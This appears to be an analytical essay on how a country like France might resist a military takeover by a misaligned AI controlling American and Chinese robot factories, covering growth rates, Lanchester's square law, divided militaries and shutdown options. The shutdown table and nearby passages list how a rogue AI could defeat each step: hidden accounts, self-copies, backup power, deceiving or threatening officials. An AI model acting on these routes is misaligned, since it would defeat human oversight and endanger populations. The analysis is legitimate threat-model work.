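China's nineteenth-century defeats by Britain and Japan fit this pattern, since China had a larger economy than either. Beckley's measure identified the winner more often than GDP alone or the standard index of national capabilities across two centuries of wars and disputes. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz refined the idea in *Bread Before Guns or Butter* (2020) by subtracting the cost of the population's basic needs from GDP.

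No such measure is very reliable. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Carroll and Kenkel found that the standard index predicted the outcomes of military disputes barely better than guessing. Most of those disputes never became wars, so the result is weaker evidence about long wars, in which armies use up their initial stocks and depend on new production. Weaker sides also win quite often. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) found that they won nearly 30% of conflicts since 1800 in which one side was at least five times stronger. They did best when they avoided direct battle and wore down the stronger side's patience. An AI might never lose patience, so winning this way would probably be much harder.

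France would start far behind. In 2025 the American economy was about nine times the size of the French one and the Chinese economy about six times, so together they were about 15 times its size. On Beckley's measure, the United States scores about 17 times as high as France, but China scores less than twice as high as France.

A robot economy would make Beckley's formula useless, because GDP per person means little if people do hardly any of the work, but it would strengthen his argument. Robots need electricity, parts and repairs, but not schools, pensions or food. An AI that did not care about the people in its territory could put almost everything else it produced into more factories and weapons, while France would still have to look after about 68 million people.

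### How fast a robot economy might grow

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of growth after AI can do nearly all mental work. First, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such a system could double about once a year with current physical technology. Finally, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

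In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described how the early growth might work. Car factories use many of the same kinds of components as robots, so governments could convert them to build robots, much as they converted civilian factories to military production in past wars. Superintelligences in a data centre would control the robots' movements as they welded, screwed and built. Until there were enough robots, AI could coach unskilled workers through the same tasks by phone. He expects whoever builds such an economy first to gain enormous economic and military advantages.

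American aircraft production in the Second World War shows how fast manufacturing could grow without AI. It rose from about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. But the growth came from converting existing industry and hiring new workers, and by the last year it had slowed to about 12%. Robot factories would have to keep doubling after they had used up such easy gains.

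Estimates of doubling times are very uncertain because nobody has built a factory that can copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar reason instead from present-day production, falling costs and the speed at which living things reproduce. A shortage of one part can slow all production. If robot factories can make everything they need except magnets, and the supply of magnets grows by 20% a year, robot production can't grow much faster for long unless the AI designs a robot that uses fewer magnets. A superintelligence might do that quickly, but it would still have to build and test the new design.

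Small differences in doubling time also lead to large differences in size. An economy that doubles every year grows to four times its original size in two years, while one that doubles every six months grows to 16 times.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker and a defender each start with one unit of forces. The attacker doubles its forces every 6 months and the defender every 12. After two years, the attacker has 16 units and the defender has 4.

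The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in the First World War why such a ratio can matter more than it seems to. Suppose each unit destroys a tenth of an enemy unit per day. On the first day, the 16 attackers destroy 1.6 defending units, or 40% of the defender's force. The 4 defenders destroy 0.4 attacking units, or 2.5% of the attacker's force. The defender loses 16 times as large a share of its force as the attacker does. Under Lanchester's square law,

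fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²,

so a ratio of 4 to 1 in numbers becomes 16 to 1 in fighting strength. If the battle continued until no defenders were left, the attacker would still have √(16² − 4²) = 15.5 units and would have lost only 3% of its force.

Each row of the table changes one assumption.

| Change | Ratio of forces after two years | Ratio of fighting strength |
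|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| The defender starts building a year early | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| The attacker starts building a year early | 16 to 1 | 256 to 1 |
| The first strike destroys half of the defender's forces and factories | 8 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| The defender destroys half of the attacker's forces and factories | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| A shortage of raw materials stops the attacker's growth after one year | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
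| The same shortage stops both sides' growth after one year | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Each defending unit is nine times as effective | 4 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| The defender doubles every 9 months instead of 12 | 2.5 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| The defender starts 15 times smaller, like the French economy | 60 to 1 | 3,600 to 1 |

An early start helps the faster-growing side more. If the defender starts a year early, each ratio in the example arrives one year later. If the attacker starts a year early, it gains two doublings, and each ratio arrives two years sooner. Losses hurt the slower side more for the same reason. If each side loses half its forces and factories, the attacker can replace them in 6 months, but the defender needs 12.

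Defenders would have to destroy about 5.6% of the attacker's forces and factories each month to slow its growth to their own rate, and about 11% to stop its growth completely. Bombing campaigns have sometimes done this much damage to particular industries, but an attacker with good air defences and underground factories would be a much harder target.

Shortages of raw materials help the defender only if they affect the attacker more. China makes around 90% of the world's strongest permanent magnets, which robots and drones use in their motors. If Consensus-1 controlled China, the defenders would probably run short first.

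The ninefold advantage in the table corresponds to an old military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times as many troops to break through a prepared defence. Under the square law, defenders who can hold out against three times their number must be nine times as effective per unit. In the example, the attacker outnumbers the defenders by more than 3 to 1 after about 19 months, so even a ninefold advantage only delays their defeat.

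The square law assumes that every unit can aim at any enemy unit. It exaggerates the attacker's advantage when units fight one against one, as when an interceptor rams a drone, because a ratio of 4 to 1 is then worth only 4 to 1. The law fits the battle of Iwo Jima well, but in studies of Kursk and the Ardennes, neither it nor Lanchester's simpler laws fitted closely. An attacker also has to move its forces across an ocean and keep them supplied there. The 16 to 1 figure is therefore a rough guide to how quickly a lead in production can become decisive, and a planner should use 4 to 1 as a more cautious figure.

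### Several militaries instead of one

The defenders would have much better prospects if the attacker never controlled the whole American or Chinese military. Buterin hopes that independent local authorities will run physical security, but Lukas Finnveden doubts that all the AI police forces in the United States could together compete with its AI-run national military. His doubt is supported by current spending, which is roughly six times as high for the American military as for state and local police.

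Finnveden suggests dividing the military itself. The government may want several companies to supply its military AI anyway, so different units could end up with different systems. If three units have equal forces and one rebels, the other two outnumber it 2 to 1 and have a 4 to 1 advantage under the square law.

Dividing a military among several AIs is useful only if developers can already make AIs that are more likely to be loyal than not. If one AI runs the whole military and has a 20% chance of being misaligned, the chance of disaster is 20%. With three independent AIs that each have a 20% chance, at least two are misaligned only about 10% of the time. But if each AI has a 60% chance of being misaligned, the chance of a misaligned majority is 65%, which is worse than the 60% risk from a single AI. Division also helps less if the AIs share a hidden flaw or join forces, which Finnveden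 fears they might do even if their histories are completely separate.

Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could build up its industry and weapons in a way that would be safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He gives three reasons why, in *AI 2027*, it would not:

- It would be expensive and would slow the country down in its race with China.
- The government decided in late 2027 that OpenBrain's AIs were aligned, and everything it has seen since then has confirmed this belief.
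- The AIs are superhuman at politics and persuasion, so they would steer the decision in their own favour.

Cost alone is not decisive, because governments sometimes pay extra to avoid relying on one supplier. The American military, for instance, buys rocket launches from more than one company. Kokotajlo's other two reasons are stronger, but they apply only after leaders trust the AI. Before then, a legislature could require separate suppliers, update systems and human commanders. If it waited until 2028 in Kokotajlo's story, it would be getting advice on the rule from the AI the rule was meant to restrain.

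Such a rule can also appeal to people who find the whole story implausible. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) disputes the view that recent incidents of AI agents hacking companies foreshadow a military overthrow of governments. Steckler thinks seizing power by force is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest, but he considers poorly controlled AI in military settings a clear and large-scale danger already. He also argues that many remedies for this danger would reduce the risk of a takeover, and that national security officials would accept them more readily if advocates left out the dramatic scenarios. Separate military systems seem to be one such remedy, because they also limit the damage from an ordinary malfunction.

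### Allies

France could fight alongside every country except the United States and China. In 2025 this coalition together produced about a third more than those two countries combined, so it would start ahead. At the growth rates in the worked example, it would keep its lead for only about five months. It could keep it longer if its members already had their own robot factories when the war began.

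A coalition of all those countries is also very unlikely. Each government would be tempted to leave the fighting to others, and the AI could offer medicines, machines or safety to countries that stayed out. In a Toronto lecture on 10 November 2026, Christiano said an AI working against a government could "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). An alliance that had already agreed who would supply weapons, food and fuel would be harder to divide than one that began negotiating after the first attack.

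Kokotajlo favours international coordination to regulate advanced AI, and he thinks it could work even if offence beats defence. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto any binding treaty, and that two of them, the United States and China, are racing each other. He considers agreements between middle powers more likely, such as one between Canada and the European Union. Such an agreement could not stop the race, but it could start a defensive alliance.

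### Acting before the factories exist

In the worked example, the attacker's advantage in fighting strength is 2 to 1 after six months, 4 to 1 after a year and 16 to 1 after two. Force is therefore more likely to stop such an attacker if it is used early. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival's AI project that comes close to dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. They think this threat could deter a dangerous race.

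Action would be most effective early, when the evidence is weakest. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI seems loyal until after it has its factories, so a government that bombed them early would appear to be attacking a peaceful country during an economic boom. If that country had nuclear weapons, it might retaliate with them. The country that hosts the AI can act early much more safely, because it can send inspectors or stop approving new factories.

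Defenders should get some warning before robots attack. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that an AI that directs robots to shoot people must already have escaped its developers' attempts to train and control it. Those controls all run on computers, so he emphasises the cyberattacks that would come before any fighting. Defenders who find evidence that an AI has tampered with its own training may therefore still have time to act. They may not have long, since according to Gibbs, Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from having moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months.

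### Switching off the attacker's computers

An AI needs electricity and computers, so defenders might be able to win by cutting these off, without defeating its army. The Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the American authorities could do this within the United States. It describes six increasingly drastic steps and how each could fail.

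| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | Its developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the data centre | The operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is compromised |
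| Force network companies to cut its connections | Many private companies | They miss one connection, or the law is unclear |
| Cut its electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | It has backup power or uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power quickly and legally today. If the companies did not cooperate, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time. They would also have to find the AI. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible locations are smaller, less visible and more numerous. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

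Their example is a hacking agent that a medium-sized company runs on rented computers. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and sends the company false records so that nothing looks wrong. Cutting the power makes the most sense against a moderately dangerous AI like this one, running on computers that officials can identify. A power cut is unlikely to work if the AI can copy itself elsewhere faster than people can find it and order the cut.

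The six steps are also poor examples of independent layers. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI would try to make them fail together, by deceiving or threatening the people who could order a shutdown and by breaking into the systems that would carry it out.

Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) examines what governments could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. It considers a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses, and specialised software that would hunt the AI or compete with it for computing power, and concludes that existing tools may not be effective.

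One government can shut down the internet in its own country, as Egypt's did for five days in 2011, but the global internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. A program built to hunt down the rogue AI would have to be good enough to beat it and still remain under control. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which drives damaging currents through wires and circuits below. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out about 300 street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away. The effects on modern electronics are hard to predict, and another nuclear power might mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

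All of these measures could hurt the people they are meant to protect. A global internet shutdown would stop card payments and many food deliveries, and it would cut off the sewage and air sensors that warn of a pathogen. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy transformers that take years to replace. An AI that had prepared for a pulse might have shielded its data centres, while hospitals and waterworks would not be shielded. Defenders would also disable their own AI if it ran on the same networks.

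A regional power cut can harm the population before it stops the AI. Suppose a data centre has three days of diesel and the surrounding city has one day of water in its tanks. If the authorities cut power to the whole region, the taps run dry two days before the AI stops. They could avoid this by cutting only the cable that supplies the data centre and stopping its fuel deliveries. A planner should check in advance whether engineers can isolate each large data centre, and whether the surrounding city can function without it.

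Christiano also described political obstacles in his Toronto lecture, listed in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) as "Staying in control of self-improving AI". He said an ordinary person could not tell whether a crisis was caused by AI or by a government or technology company abusing its power. An AI could encourage this confusion while the government tried to shut it down. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also mentioned the risks of giving up AI while other companies and countries keep using it. A country that turned off its AI during a war might lose its logistics and air defence.

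A company could face a similar problem internally. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks a company might not be able to afford to undo a takeover of its systems like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their test, if the agents were much more capable. Zvi comments that this is probably a central point of disagreement, because many people doubt such an incident could grow out of control.

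Christiano proposes slowing AI development now, until companies and governments have built what they would need to slow it later. Gibbs quotes him as saying that "our brakes are not good enough". The preparations would cost little compared with a war, and might include a register of large data centres, a judge on call, remote switches that don't depend on the AI, and regular drills. None of this would help France against Consensus-1, whose computers would be in the United States and China, under governments that trusted it. Shutdown is useful mainly before an AI has captured the authorities that could order it.

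### What surviving the first strike still gains

A country that survives the first strike gains time, but the value of that time depends on what changes during it. In the summer of 1940 Britain avoided defeat but had no way to defeat Germany. By the end of 1941 the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, and their production helped to decide it. Japan, by contrast, succeeded in the first months after Pearl Harbor but then fell behind as American factories built several times as many aircraft as its own.

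A failed strike would also be a warning that is hard to explain away. It would give leaders who had trusted the AI proof of its intentions, undermining the second of Kokotajlo's three reasons and reducing the confusion Christiano describes. People in the AI's own territory might begin to sabotage its factories, and neutral governments might join the defenders. These effects would be smaller if the AI could persuade these groups that someone else was responsible for the strike.

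Surviving institutions are needed to use the warning. Somebody has to negotiate with allies, ration food, convert factories and order data centres to disconnect.

Surviving can also give the defenders bargaining power. Finland held off a much larger Soviet army for three and a half months in 1939–40. It gave up about a tenth of its territory in the peace treaty but kept its independence, partly because Stalin had other threats to worry about. France would also have its roughly 290 nuclear warheads. If a submarine survived the first strike, its commander could threaten the power stations and chip factories that Consensus-1 depends on. The risk of losing them if its strike failed would help to deter the AI. But using the weapons would kill many Americans or Chinese who had no say in what the AI did, and the threat would stop being effective once the AI had spread out its factories or built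 good missile defences. An AI that wanted all of France's land would also have less reason to settle than Stalin did.

Growth rates mostly determine whether weak success leads to victory or only delays defeat. Suppose the defenders can hold out until the attacker outnumbers them 3 to 1. The ratio is 1.5 to 1 after the first strike and doubles every year, so they can last for one year. If allies then double the defenders' forces, the defenders gain a second year. If a raid destroys half of the attacker's forces and factories, they gain a third. But they still lose in the end unless they grow as fast as the attacker or permanently slow its growth, which they could do by building their own robot factories, cutting off a material the attacker cannot replace, or shutting down enough of its computers.

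A country with no realistic prospect of doing any of these would only postpone its defeat, but it might still prefer that to surrender. Surrender might not save the population, because Christiano thinks many people could die during an AI takeover, or soon afterwards if humans could no longer keep their environment habitable. A year's delay would at least give tens of millions of people another year of life, during which the attacker might make a mistake or run into an unexpected shortage.
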